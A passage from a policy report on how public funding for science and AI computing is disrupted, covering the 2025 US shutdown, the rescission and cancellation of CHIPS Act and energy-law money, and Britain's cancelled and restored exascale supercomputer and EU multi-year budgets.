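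The parties also disagreed about how long the next CR should last. Trapnell writes that the administration reportedly suggested March 31, while some Democrats preferred a date in February. With an extension to March 31, programs would spend 182 days, half the fiscal year, under CRs. Without an anomaly, the growing program in the example could commit $199 million by then, compared with the $499 million in its plan.

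## The 43-day US government shutdown of 2025

Much of the government shut down on October 1, 2025, because Congress had passed neither a continuing resolution (CR) nor any of its 12 regular spending bills. The dispute was about health insurance, not science or technology. According to Scientific American's *Government Shutdown Leaves Scientists in Limbo* (2025), Democrats wanted the spending bill to extend popular health-care subsidies, and Republicans refused to negotiate on that condition. The shutdown ended after 43 days, on November 12, when President Trump signed a CR that ran to the end of January. No earlier shutdown had lasted more than 35 days.

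Two kinds of work can continue in a shutdown, as the Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026) explains. Exempt work has money from an appropriation that has not expired, so the agency can pay its staff on time. Excepted work has no money, but the law allows it, mainly to protect life or property, and the staff have to wait for their pay. Agencies must furlough everyone else, sending them home without pay until the shutdown ends.

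### Who went home and what continued

The National Science Foundation (NSF), NASA and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, each furloughed about 80% of their federal staff, but the effects on their work were very different.

| Organization | Federal staff furloughed | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | About 80%, from October 1 | New grants and proposal reviews | Research and construction that already had money |
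| NASA | 15,094 of 18,218, from October 1 | Most research and new grants | The Artemis Moon program, as excepted work |
| NNSA | About 1,400 of 1,775, from October 20 | Most federal oversight of the laboratories | Laboratories and factories, on money from earlier years |

NSF, which mainly pays for research at universities, made no awards from September 24 to November 18. Grant Witness (2026) searched the agency's award records and found that this gap of 38 working days was the longest since at least 1970. NSF usually pauses for about two weeks when the fiscal year changes, so the shutdown does not explain the whole gap. Five of the 38 days came before the shutdown began on October 1, and four came after the government reopened.

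In the first two weeks of the shutdown, NSF canceled more than 40 panels of scientists due to judge grant proposals. The agency turned off furloughed employees' remote access and told them in its *Employee Lapse FAQs* (2025) that even answering work email would violate the Antideficiency Act.

Researchers who already had grants could keep working if they didn't need help from NSF staff. But most federal grants repay a university after it has spent its own money. Zhang (2025), in *Science Agencies Face Backlogs Following Record-long Shutdown*, quotes a researcher at North Carolina State University who said repayments there were "down to a fraction". The university used its cash reserves to pay graduate students and young researchers. A team at Auburn University did not know whether its grant would be renewed and could not promise its students stipends for the following summer.

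NASA kept just over 3,100 employees at work, compared with 1,300 in its 2023 shutdown plan. According to *NASA closes doors to 15,000 employees as US government shutdown begins*, this was probably because NASA now excepted all of Artemis, not only the work needed for safety. An internal email published in NASA Watch's *HLS Is excepted work* (2025) shows that the agency's chief financial officer had approved the lunar lander program as excepted work. The lander was years away from carrying astronauts, which suggests an administration can stretch the safety exception to cover a project it considers important.

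An exception does not provide money, however. In late October, *NASA races to keep Artemis II on schedule* (Clark, 2025) reported that neither civil servants nor contractors were being paid for this work. Other NASA contractors could continue if their contracts were already funded and they did not need a closed building or a furloughed official. After the shutdown, NASA postponed most of the affected deadlines for research proposals by at least 30 days (NASA, 2025).

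NNSA operated for almost three weeks on money from earlier years. Then its account for federal salaries ran out, and on October 20 it furloughed employees for the first time in its 25-year history. The field offices that oversee Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the weapons laboratories, sent home 152 people and kept 14, according to KANW's *National Nuclear Security Agency confirms 152 furloughed at offices in Albuquerque* (2025). The laboratories stayed open.

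### Why the laboratories outlasted their own agency

Private contractors run Los Alamos, Sandia and most of NNSA's other sites, and they can keep spending money already obligated to their contracts. However, an agency can't use money appropriated only for the previous fiscal year to pay its own staff for October, because that would be a new commitment.

The Energy Department, which includes NNSA, has unusually long-lasting money. GAO cites a 2018 estimate that about 92% of the department's budget authority was no-year money, which stays available until it is spent. Nuclear News' *DOE, NRC prepare for government shutdown* (2025) reported that the department planned to furlough about 8,100 employees. But the Department of Energy (2025) said each office would stay open until it had spent its carryover, the money left from earlier years.

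A simple calculation shows how long a reserve lasts:

weeks of work = usable reserve ÷ weekly spending

A laboratory that spends $1 billion a year spends about $19 million a week. With $100 million in reserve, it could continue for just over five weeks, but it would need about $118 million, or 12% of its yearly spending, to get through all 43 days. If it cut its spending by a quarter, for example by stopping travel and purchases, the same reserve would last a third longer.

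It is hard to know how much of the reserve is usable. At the end of August 2025, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had paid out $26.06 billion of the $41.59 billion available to it (Salem 2025, *NNSA funded until Oct. 10, Energy Secretary Chris Wright says*). It had been spending about $550 million a week, so the remaining $15.53 billion should have lasted until March 2026. Yet the salaries account was empty by October 18. On October 28 a trade group wrote to Congress about NNSA's contractors, who had two to four weeks of funding left (Salem 2025, *Contractor group says NNSA contractors have 2-4 weeks of funding left*). Most of the $15.53 billion was presumably set aside for construction, equipment and other purposes, so NNSA could not simply use it for wages.

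The shutdown ended at about the time the first contractors expected to exhaust their reserves. Salem (2025), in *Fleischmann*, reported that they had not furloughed anyone, but that Representative Chuck Fleischmann of Tennessee thought the sites might need months to catch up. Reserves have not always been this large. During the 16-day shutdown of 2013, the American Physical Society warned that the Department of Energy's 17 laboratories were preparing to close at the end of October.

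Money from outside the yearly spending bills protected other projects. The National Institute of Standards and Technology could keep paying for semiconductor research with money from the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act. The July 2025 reconciliation law had given the Pentagon money for missile defense and quantum computing.

Managers can't build up large reserves without attracting attention. The Energy Department reviews contractors' unused money when it exceeds set percentages of available funds, and GAO has checked NNSA's balances against these limits for congressional committees. A laboratory that saves enough for a long shutdown may therefore appear to have more money than it needs, and Congress could reduce its next appropriation.

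The executive can also divert a reserve to another purpose. Zhang reported that the administration took more than $9 billion from the Pentagon's research funds during the shutdown to pay military personnel.

### Lost work and delayed work

Two weeks before the shutdown ended, the Congressional Budget Office's *A Quantitative Analysis of the Effects of the Government Shutdown* (2025) estimated that a six-week shutdown, the length this one reached, would reduce economic output by $28 billion in the last three months of 2025. It projected that the economy would recover all but $11 billion of that by the end of 2026.

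The $11 billion is the value of the work that furloughed employees did not do. The Congressional Budget Office expected an average of about 650,000 employees to be on furlough. They would receive back pay, but the government would not recover the lost work.

The office estimated that a much larger amount of spending, $54 billion, would only be delayed. This consisted of $36 billion for goods and services (including research contracts), $16 billion for pay and $2 billion for food benefits. The office assumed that agencies would make up half of the goods and services spending in the quarter when the shutdown ended and the rest in the next one.

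NSF recovered more slowly. The day after the government reopened, its acting director told staff that the agency could not make up the lost time or carry out everything it had planned for the year. NSF still had to commit as much of its FY2026 money as possible by September 30, 2026. Its *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a December 1 memo, reduced the minimum number of reviews for most proposals from three to two and allowed officials to recommend some grants without a panel discussion. Panels did not restart until December 8.

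By mid-June 2026, NSF had spent 20% of its yearly budget and made 30% as many awards as was normal by that date before Trump's second term. The shutdown can't explain most of this, because it took up only about a sixth of the fiscal year to that point. The agency had also lost many staff, and Grant Witness also blames layoffs and slow grantmaking under the administration. But the shutdown still mattered, because an agency that was already understaffed was much less likely to clear a six-week backlog.

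### The lapses of 2026

Funding lapsed again on Saturday, January 31, 2026, because Congress had not passed six of the 12 spending bills. The lapse affected the Defense Department and other agencies, but it ended the following Tuesday, so it covered only two working days.

The next shutdown affected only the Department of Homeland Security. It began on February 14, 2026, and lasted 76 days for most of the department and 116 days for the Border Patrol and Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Both periods were longer than the 2025 shutdown.

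The Department of Homeland Security's experience shows how much multi-year money can help. The 2025 reconciliation law had given it more than $190 billion, including a flexible $10 billion for costs related to border security. During the two long lapses, the administration used that $10 billion to pay about 70,000 law enforcement employees. Airport screeners worked without pay for most of that time, until the president ordered the department in late March to pay them from the same money. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect computer networks, received no reconciliation money and furloughed about 60% of its staff.

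The $10 billion did not cover operating costs. By March the Coast Guard had $200 million in bills that it could not pay until the lapse ended.

Work did not always continue even when money was available. The disaster relief fund had $9.3 billion for major disasters at the end of January, and recovery work had continued in earlier shutdowns. This time the department announced it would pay only for responses to immediate threats, although it reportedly released $5 billion for recovery a few days later.

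### What a similar pause could do to an AI project

These agencies provide only indirect evidence about how a shutdown would affect a government AI project. Construction already under way on a computing cluster could probably continue if the builder had enough money under contract. NSF at first allowed its large construction projects to continue for up to 30 days. On October 24, Kashmer (2025), the head of the branch that supports them, told managers that work should continue past that limit if money was available and federal staff were not needed. A chip order that needed an official's approval would probably have waited at least six weeks, and might have lost its place in the manufacturer's queue.

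The effect on a finished cluster would have depended on who ran it. A contractor with a usable reserve of 12% could have operated normally throughout the 2025 shutdown. A cluster run by federal employees on one-year money would probably have had to stop its research. The property exception would have covered guards and maintenance, and some equipment might have stayed on at a low level to prevent damage. The administration could also have excepted the whole project, as NASA did with Artemis, if it was willing to have the staff work unpaid.

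Leaving a $5 billion computing cluster idle for 43 days would waste about $118 million of its purchase price if its useful life were five years, before counting electricity or wages.

A training run, the weeks or months of computing that produce an AI model, would lose little work if it stopped. Operators regularly save copies of the unfinished model and can restart from the latest one. But a 90-day run that paused for 43 days would take at least 133 days, and the team would have to come back together before the run could resume. Energy Secretary Chris Wright made a similar point about the weapons program, calling a shutdown "highly disruptive" because the department would have to reassemble its operations afterward.

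The effect on recruitment could last longest. Federal employees received back pay, but contractors had no guarantee of it. After the 2019 shutdown, only some contractors were paid for the lost time. During the 2025 shutdown, the administration also sent layoff notices to hundreds of employees at the Energy Department and other agencies. Courts blocked the layoffs, and the law that reopened the government canceled them.

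In February 2026, officials from several parts of Homeland Security told Congress that shutdowns disrupt hiring and training, and the effects can linger where an agency is trying to grow or build specialized skills. A new AI project would be trying to do both. Its best candidates would often also have private offers, and by December 2026 they would know that federal funding had lapsed three times in 14 months and could lapse again on December 11.

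## The CHIPS Act and the energy laws of 2021 and 2022: money voted early, then withdrawn or changed

In 2021 and 2022 Congress passed, and President Joe Biden signed, three laws that provided several years of money at once for computer chips, energy projects and climate programs. Agencies could spend the money without a new vote each year, and a continuing resolution (CR) could not hold it at the previous year's rate. When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, tens of billions of dollars were still unspent, and his administration opposed many of the projects they were meant to fund.

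### What the three laws provided

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 appropriated $39 billion to subsidize chip factories in the United States. It made $19 billion available immediately and $5 billion more in each of the next four fiscal years. The act also appropriated $11 billion for chip research over the same period.

The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 gave the Department of Energy about $62 billion, mostly in yearly portions from FY2022 to FY2026. The later portions were advance appropriations, so Congress approved the FY2026 money in 2021.

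The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 provided most of its climate support as tax credits, but it also funded grants. Its Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund received $27 billion, which the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to obligate by September 30, 2024.

Members of both parties voted for the chips and infrastructure laws. Democrats passed the Inflation Reduction Act through reconciliation, without any Republican votes. In July 2025, Republicans used the same procedure to repeal parts of it.

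### Research money that Congress authorized but did not provide

Research agencies got much less from the CHIPS and Science Act than chip manufacturers did. The act authorized large increases for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Energy Department's Office of Science and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, but Congress still had to provide the money in yearly spending bills.

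Congress provided less than it had authorized at the first opportunity, four months after the act passed. The three agencies received $19.6 billion for FY2023, 12% less than the authorized $22.4 billion, according to *CHIPS and Science Funding Update* by the Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group. A program to build up regional technology centers received $500 million that year, out of the $10 billion the act had authorized over five years.

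The gap between authorized and actual funding then grew, partly because a 2023 agreement on the federal debt limit capped the part of the budget that pays for research. The act authorized $16.7 billion for NSF for FY2025, and Congress provided about $9.1 billion. The act authorized $17.8 billion for FY2026, but Trump requested about $3.9 billion and the House Appropriations Committee proposed $7.0 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

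### How Congress took back unobligated money

The July 2025 reconciliation law rescinded unobligated money that Congress had provided for several Energy Department programs in the Inflation Reduction Act. It also repealed the section that had created the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund and rescinded the fund's unobligated money. EPA had already awarded nearly all of the fund's $27 billion, so the rescission itself removed little.

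In its FY2026 spending bill, Congress redirected nearly $5.2 billion of the infrastructure law's energy money that was still uncommitted, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that campaigns against wasteful spending. Congress took the money from carbon capture, renewable energy and a program to keep old nuclear plants open, and put about $3.1 billion of it into new reactors. The group considered many of the original projects wasteful, but wanted Congress to cancel the money rather than spend it on nuclear companies that were already heavily subsidized.

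In April 2026 the president asked for a much larger change. He proposed canceling $15.2 billion of the infrastructure law's unobligated energy money and moving another $4.7 billion to new purposes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). Together these amounts are nearly a third of what the law had given the department. The White House described the programs to be canceled, which included renewable energy, electric vehicles and removing carbon dioxide from the air, as "costly technologies burdensome to ratepayers and consumers". Of the $4.7 billion, $3.5 billion would help keep coal, gas, nuclear and other steady sources of electricity running, and the rest would pay for a new office for AI and quantum computing.

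The House Appropriations Committee adopted neither proposal, but its bill would still take $2.8 billion from infrastructure-law programs and use nearly all of it for reactor demonstrations. In a summary of the bill, the committee's Democrats objected that this and other cuts would raise energy costs. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of November.

The Energy Department's Office of Clean Energy Demonstrations, created in 2021, managed $27 billion. By November 2025 it had committed just over $18 billion to about 100 projects, leaving about a third of the money uncommitted after four years. Faster contracting would have protected more of the money from Congress but given the office less time to reject bad projects. Congress abolished the office in the FY2026 bill.

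### Canceling awards that agencies had already signed

An agency can also end a signed award without asking Congress. The unspent money usually goes back to the agency's account. If it has not expired, the agency can use it for something else, or Congress can rescind it.

On October 1, 2025, the first day of the shutdown, the Energy Department ended hundreds of clean-energy awards worth about $7.5 billion. They were in sixteen states that had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and had two Democratic senators. The day before, Trump had said the government could do "irreversible" things to Democrats during a shutdown, such as "cutting programs that they like", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *City of Saint Paul, Minnesota v. Wright*.

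The department said publicly that the projects were not economically viable and did not meet the country's energy needs. But in court, a Justice Department lawyer argued in December that the president could cancel every discretionary grant planned for states that had voted against him, according to Law360. In a July 2026 filing, the government stated that officials had chosen nearly 300 grants to cancel "solely" on this basis, according to Thomas (2026) in *Energy Department pulled grant money from states that didn't vote for Trump*.

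Judge Amit Mehta ruled in January 2026 that the cancellations violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. E&E News' *Judge rejects Trump DOE grant cancellations in blue states* reports that the Energy Department had spared nearly identical projects in states that voted for Trump. Mehta accepted that politics can play a part in such decisions, but said there must be a rational link between the government's aims and how it chose which grants to cancel.

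His ruling restored only the seven awards in the lawsuit. In April he declined to forbid similar cancellations, because the plaintiffs had their grants back and could not show that a new threat was imminent. Another ruling, in June, restored 11 projects worth $82.1 million (DiGangi 2026), about 1% of the $7.5 billion. An organization that could not afford to sue had much less chance of getting its money back.

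Other agencies relied on a clause in White House budget office regulations about grants that no longer serve "agency priorities". If each new administration could use this clause when priorities changed, almost any multi-year grant would be at risk after an election. In July 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts sided with 24 states, ruling that the administration had misused the clause, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office. In August an appeals court in Boston barred EPA and other agencies from freezing grants in bulk, but said judges could not order the agencies to pay, according to Guillén (2026) in *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*.

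### The climate grants at Citibank

The Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund's largest grants were further along than the energy awards because the money had already moved into accounts in the recipients' names at Citibank. EPA had awarded the $20 billion in August 2024 to eight nonprofits that would lend it to clean-energy projects. Climate United Fund received $6.97 billion of it.

EPA froze the accounts in early 2025 and then terminated the grants, citing possible fraud, waste and a mismatch with its priorities. EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, called it a "clear-cut case of waste and abuse". The agency produced no evidence of fraud when a judge asked for it, according to JURIST's *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration wrongly terminated climate funds* (2026). Five recipients with about $16 billion in grants are suing for access to the money.

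Much of the case is about which court should hear it. The administration says the recipients have an ordinary contract dispute, which belongs in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award damages but generally cannot order an agency to restore a grant. A recipient could win there years later, after its staff had left and its projects had collapsed. The recipients say that EPA broke the law that created the program, and that a regular federal court can therefore stop the agency.

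A panel of three appeals judges agreed with EPA in September 2025. On August 4, 2026, the full court voted 6 to 4 to reinstate an order protecting the grants. Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* explains that the judges disagreed about what the July 2025 repeal had changed. Five thought the repeal probably did not affect money that EPA had already obligated and paid into the accounts, while four thought EPA could probably now end the grants legally.

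The tenth judge, Patricia Millett, voted to protect the grants but doubted that a court could make EPA pay to administer the program from other funds, because Congress had rescinded the money for that work. If other judges agree, Congress could weaken a $20 billion program by removing its much smaller administrative budget.

The recipients still can't use the money. The appeals court put its ruling on hold, and the administration asked the Supreme Court on November 2 to review the case. By December 3 the Court had not said whether it would, and a separate agreement kept the money frozen (Johansson 2026, *EPA climate grants*). If the justices refuse to hear the case, the nonprofits could regain access (Phillis 2026). According to Columbia's analysis, which supports the recipients, the Supreme Court could well rule against them.

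In September 2026 another judge, a Trump appointee, ruled that EPA had unlawfully ended Solar for All, which paid for solar power in poorer communities from a separate part of the same fund (Green 2026).

### Natcast: an agreement designed to be hard to cancel

Natcast was a nonprofit created in 2023 to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a research center required by the CHIPS Act. In January 2025, during the Biden administration's final week, the Commerce Department signed a long-term agreement with Natcast. The department announced an award of up to $6.3 billion, but the Trump administration later put the total at $7.4 billion.

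The agreement protected Natcast in two unusual ways. It allowed advance payments, according to the Washington Examiner, and it left out the standard clause that lets the government end a contract for its own convenience (Verdict). Without that clause, a new administration would have had more trouble ending the agreement just because it preferred another plan.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick avoided this problem in August 2025 by declaring that the agreement had never been valid. The Commerce Department's *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025) states that a federal law restricting agencies from creating corporations had barred the Biden administration from establishing Natcast, so the department did not have to follow the agreement's terms. Lutnick also called Natcast a "slush fund" for Biden loyalists.

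The Biden administration had some reason to use an outside organization, because the CHIPS Act described the center as a "public private-sector consortium". But the act required the department itself to establish the center. Signing an unusually protective agreement in Biden's last week as president also made it easier for the next administration to portray it as an attempt to escape the new administration's control.

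Natcast did not survive the change of administration, but the research money appropriated for it remained available to the Commerce Department. By November 2025 the department planned to distribute billions of dollars through a single competition, which AIP described as a "venture-capital approach". The Star reported that neither Natcast nor the department immediately said how much the nonprofit had already spent.

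### Intel: grants exchanged for shares

Intel, the largest American chipmaker, kept its money but had to give the government shares in return. By August 2025 it had received $2.2 billion of its CHIPS Act grants and was waiting for another $5.7 billion. It also had a $3.2 billion award under Secure Enclave, a program to make chips for the military. Under a deal announced that month, the government used the $8.9 billion from the unpaid grants and Secure Enclave to buy 433.3 million Intel shares at $20.47 each (Manufacturing Dive), a stake of about 10%.

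Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, so the government's stake was worth about $10.7 billion. Intel had in effect given up that stake for $8.9 billion that the government had already awarded it. Fortune calculated the government's paper gain at $1.9 billion.

In return, the government dropped its right to share in certain profits and to demand that Intel repay the $2.2 billion it had already received. The government took no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It gained the right to buy another 5% of the company if Intel gave up majority ownership of its foundry, the business that makes chips for other companies (GovConWire).

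Lutnick argued that taxpayers should get a share of the companies they support. Senator Bernie Sanders, usually a strong critic of Trump, agreed. Some Republicans did not, and Senator Rand Paul called government ownership of Intel a step toward socialism. The deal showed other companies that a president could demand new terms for a grant after it was awarded but before it was paid.

The table compares Intel's grants with money at other stages.

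| How far the money had got | Example | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized only | Three research agencies, FY2023 | Congress provided $19.6 billion of $22.4 billion |
| Appropriated but not obligated | Infrastructure-law energy money | Congress redirected $5.2 billion; the president asked to cancel or move $19.9 billion |
| Obligated | Energy awards ended in October 2025 | The department canceled $7.5 billion; courts restored a small part |
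| Obligated but unpaid | Intel's remaining grants | The government exchanged $5.7 billion for shares |
| In recipients' accounts at Citibank | Climate grants | About $16 billion remained frozen |
| Paid to the company | Intel's first grants | Intel kept $2.2 billion, with fewer conditions |

Money was generally safer the closer it was to being paid to the recipient, but politics also mattered. The administration wanted more American chip factories and nuclear plants and opposed most of the climate programs, so Intel's unpaid grants were probably safer than a solar project's would have been at the same stage. The climate grants were an exception to the general pattern, because the nonprofits could not spend the money even though it was already in the bank.

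### Pocket rescissions: waiting for the money to expire

The administration also found a way to cancel unobligated money without a vote in Congress. In a pocket rescission, the president proposes canceling money so late in the fiscal year that it expires during the 45 days he may withhold it. The agency then loses the money even if Congress does not act on the proposal.

Trump did this in 2025 with $4.9 billion of foreign aid. Aid groups sued, but the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding the money. In a brief order quoted in Roll Call's *Trump's funding cancellation violates budget law, GAO says* (2026), the Court found that the government had "made a sufficient showing" that the law did not allow the lawsuit. The Court also cited possible harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs, but it did not make a final ruling on whether the tactic is legal.

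On September 25, 2026, the White House tried again, with $810 million for health, education and other programs. The fiscal year had five days left, and the House was in recess until after the November elections. Even without the recess, the 45-day period would have lasted until at least November 9.

GAO responded four days later in *Impoundment Control Act of 1974*, concluding that the president cannot withhold the money until it expires and must make it available unless Congress passes a law rescinding it. The White House argues that the 1974 act allows pocket rescissions because it does not expressly forbid them. Its budget director, Russell Vought, dismissed GAO as "hyper partisan". Some Republicans agreed with GAO, including Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee.

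GAO had already ruled against the administration over individual programs. In May 2025, for example, it found that the Transportation Department had illegally withheld money from the infrastructure law for electric vehicle chargers. The department restarted that program in August with new rules, after a court ordered it to release money to some states.

GAO's rulings do not bind the president. GAO can sue the administration, but the Supreme Court's 2025 order suggests that organizations expecting the money may not be able to sue under the 1974 act themselves. More broadly, spending law is "often exempt from judicial review", according to *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review.

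A pocket rescission works only on money that is about to expire. Congress could protect a long project by making its money available until spent, as it did with much of the infrastructure law's energy funding. It could also set the expiration date a few years after the agency expects to sign its last contract. The president could still ask for an ordinary rescission, but Congress would have to agree.

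## Britain's national AI supercomputers, and multi-year budgets in Europe and China

American projects often lose funding because Congress and the president can block each other. This rarely happens in Britain, where the governing party normally has a majority in the House of Commons and Parliament approves the spending that ministers propose. Britain therefore has no government shutdowns, but its governments do cancel technology projects. On August 2, 2024, four weeks after winning a general election, Labour shelved £1.3 billion (about $1.7 billion) of computing projects that the previous Conservative government had announced. According to The Herald, £800 million of this was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh. The other £500 million was for the AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and small companies free computing time for AI work.

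### What Labour shelved

The Edinburgh machine would have been Britain's first exascale computer, able to do a billion billion calculations a second. It would have been about 50 times as fast as ARCHER2, the national supercomputer that opened in Edinburgh in 2021. The first draft of the business case for the exascale machine dates from August 2019, according to *National Supercomputing* (2025) by Mark Parsons, who directs EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing center.

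The government did not approve that first proposal, but official reviews in 2021 and 2023 repeated the advice. In March 2023 the Conservative chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, announced about £900 million for the exascale computer and the AI Research Resource, according to EPCC's *Edinburgh to lead new era of UK supercomputing*. Ministers chose Edinburgh as the site that October. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, planned to appoint a preferred bidder to install the first part in 2025, according to its *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced*.

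Labour said it was dropping the projects because the previous government's spending plans contained no new money for them. The Conservatives disputed this. Their technology spokesman, Alan Mak, called the Edinburgh project "fully funded" in Parliament (Hansard, *Oral Answers to Questions*, 2025).

Later official accounts attribute the cancellation to pressure on the budget. *DSIT’s investment in research infrastructure* (2026), a review by Parliament's spending auditor, the National Audit Office, cites "short-term affordability challenges". Ian Chapman, who became head of UKRI in 2025, told members of Parliament that there was not enough "fiscal headroom" (Public Accounts Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Neither account suggests that the government had decided Britain didn't need the computer.

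### Why the announcement gave so little protection

Hunt announced the money in a Budget, the chancellor's yearly statement on taxes and spending. But the Treasury sets departments' spending limits for several years at a time in spending reviews. Parliament still votes on the money each year, and it approves part of the next year's money in advance so departments can keep operating until the main vote.

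The spending review in force in 2023 covered the years up to March 2025. Since installation was due to begin in 2025, most of the bills would have come in later years, for which the Treasury had not yet set departmental budgets. This probably explains why the two parties disagreed about whether the money existed. The Conservatives had promised it and expected to provide it in the next review, but Labour won the election before that review took place.

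Hunt's promise was a little like an American authorization, but weaker in that Parliament had not put it into law. British ministers could shelve the Edinburgh computer with an announcement, without the kind of public vote in the US House needed to end the Super Collider.

The government kept another £300 million for the AI Research Resource because that money was already in place and distributed.

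### The cost of stopping and restarting

On June 11, 2025, a little over ten months after the cancellation, the UK government restored the Edinburgh project with up to £750 million. This time the money was part of a spending review.

| | Plan in October 2023 | Plan in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Government money | £800 million | Up to £750 million, including five years of operation |
| Choice of supplier | 2025 | Early 2027 |
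| Start | First part installed in 2025 | Switched on in December 2027, open to researchers in early 2028 |
| Speed | Exascale | Exascale only in the best case |

The computer will therefore arrive at least two years later than planned. The cancellation directly accounts for about ten months of the delay. The government began looking for a supplier at the end of July 2026, 13 months after it restored the money. It probably spent some of that time revising a design that had become outdated. Slow decisions had also delayed the project long before Labour took office.

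The university had already prepared much of the site. It had spent £31 million on a new wing for the computer when the government withdrew its support, Data Center Dynamics reported. It had also paid for a 30-megawatt grid connection. The National Audit Office notes that a new connection can take several years, and that the computer could not start in 2027 without this one. The existing computer room still needed a large extension. Builders finished the extension's steel frame in September 2026, according to EPCC's *AI Minister marks milestone on supercomputer build* (2026), and the room will have five times as much power as before.

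Waiting also had some benefits. Parsons estimated in 2025 that an exascale machine would need only 8,000 to 12,000 of the chips available by early 2027, compared with 24,000 in the 2024 design. EPCC (2026) adds that scientists have had time to adapt widely used programs to this kind of computer. Delay doesn't make a collider tunnel cheaper in this way. But supercomputers usually need replacing after about five years, so a late one is behind newer machines for more of its working life. ARCHER2 opened 18 months late and ranked 22nd in the world, and the National Audit Office calculates that it would have ranked 13th if it had opened on time in May 2020.

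ARCHER2 was due to close in November 2026, at least 13 months before its replacement starts. Parsons, who had warned in 2025 that Britain could be left without a national service, calls UKRI's decision to close it so early inexplicable. Chapman said that several smaller computers would together provide more capacity than ARCHER2 during the gap. Some simulations need one very large machine, though, so the smaller computers may not suit every project. In *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, the scientist Peter Coveney and the writer Roger Highfield (2024) called more broadly for a long-term plan that could survive changes in political priorities.

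### The AI Research Resource after the cut

The £250 million first stage of the AI Research Resource paid for two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the consultants London Economics called the speed of the machines' setup "remarkable". Researchers at 43 universities used them for 414 projects. Isambard-AI fell from 11th in the world in November 2025 to 15th a year later, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th.

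In June 2025 the government promised about £1 billion, twice the sum it had shelved the year before, to expand the program's computing capacity 20-fold by 2030. A year later it announced a new £750 million AI supercomputer, separate from the one in Edinburgh. It set aside £400 million of this for chips, including £150 million for new designs from startups and British firms. The machine is due in 2030, according to Reuters' *UK sets out $1.5 billion AI hardware plan with supercomputer, chip funding* (2026). At the end of July 2026 the government was still looking for a site, as the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Expression of Interest* (2026) shows.

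Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister of a Labour government soon after the announcement, and the government's website now labels DSIT's *UK AI Hardware Plan* as a policy of the Starmer government. The new AI supercomputer looks safer than the Edinburgh project did in 2024, because DSIT's top official told the Public Accounts Committee that the current spending review already funds the program's expansion. But that review ends in March 2030, so if the supercomputer runs late, some of its costs could fall in years that no spending review has covered.

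### Cuts during a spending review

A spending review sets departments' budgets for several years, but the Treasury can still change them. In June 2026 the government cut every department's capital budget, which includes research, by 1% over four years to help pay for defense. In October the new chancellor, John Healey, cut another 1% from the three years starting in 2027–28, according to *The Budget* (Coe, 2026). If the science ministry passed on the full 2% evenly, a £750 million project would lose £15 million. A project could survive that loss, but its managers now know that the Treasury can cut a multi-year budget twice in five months.

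Research agencies also cancel projects when their own budgets are too small. UKRI wanted about £470 million a year for large new research facilities, but after the 2025 spending review it allocated an average of £265 million a year. In December 2025 it dropped four projects that it had approved and announced, including an upgrade to a detector at CERN. They had received only small amounts for preliminary work.

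In another case, UKRI spent £46 million upgrading a research aircraft and then decided in February 2026 to retire it. By then the upgrade was late, and the agency thought the aircraft would be too expensive to keep flying. Seventeen departments together lost £6.6 billion to canceled programs, uncollected debts and fraud in 2024–25 (Lago, 2026, *MPs urge government to probe root causes*). Losses had reached £14 billion the year before, after the government canceled the northern part of a high-speed railway.

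British projects also can't always use their money when they need it. From November 2023 to July 2025, UKRI did not let its large infrastructure projects bring spending forward, because it expected to exceed its overall budget. Faster projects therefore could not use money that late ones had left unspent. Together the projects spent £81 million less than planned, and UKRI did not add that amount to the fund's later budgets.

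The Treasury has tried to reduce these problems. Under the latest settlement, DSIT could move 1.5% of its spending between years, and Chapman thought that was about enough. The Treasury has also approved ten-year budgets for a few institutions. The National Quantum Computing Centre, which tests early quantum computers, will get at least £287 million over ten years. Officials don't want many ten-year budgets, because these would leave less money for new discoveries. Chapman quoted a foreign counterpart who said that seven-year budgets were both the best and the worst thing about science in their country.

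### The European Union's seven-year budget

The European Union also plans its spending seven years at a time. Its current budget framework covers 2021 to 2027 and allows about €1.2 trillion at current prices. Every member government and the European Parliament had to approve it. The governments and Parliament still adopt a budget each year within the framework's limits. If they miss the deadline, the EU can generally spend one-twelfth of the previous year's budget each month. This prevents a shutdown but limits programs that are due to grow, much as a US continuing resolution does.

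An election in one country can't undo the framework, because changing it also requires unanimity. But the governments can still agree to cut technology funding. In February 2024 they revised the framework, mainly to provide aid to Ukraine, and cut €2.1 billion from the EU's main research program. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had asked for €10 billion of new money for strategic technologies, and the governments agreed to €1.5 billion.

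The EU relies heavily on private money for its largest AI computing centers, called gigafactories. In February 2025 the Commission announced a plan to raise €20 billion for them, and soon afterward set a target of up to five sites with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each. It has since enlarged the plan. Under the funding rules, the EU pays up to 17% of a site's capital costs, and participating countries contribute at least as much. Private investors would provide most of the rest.

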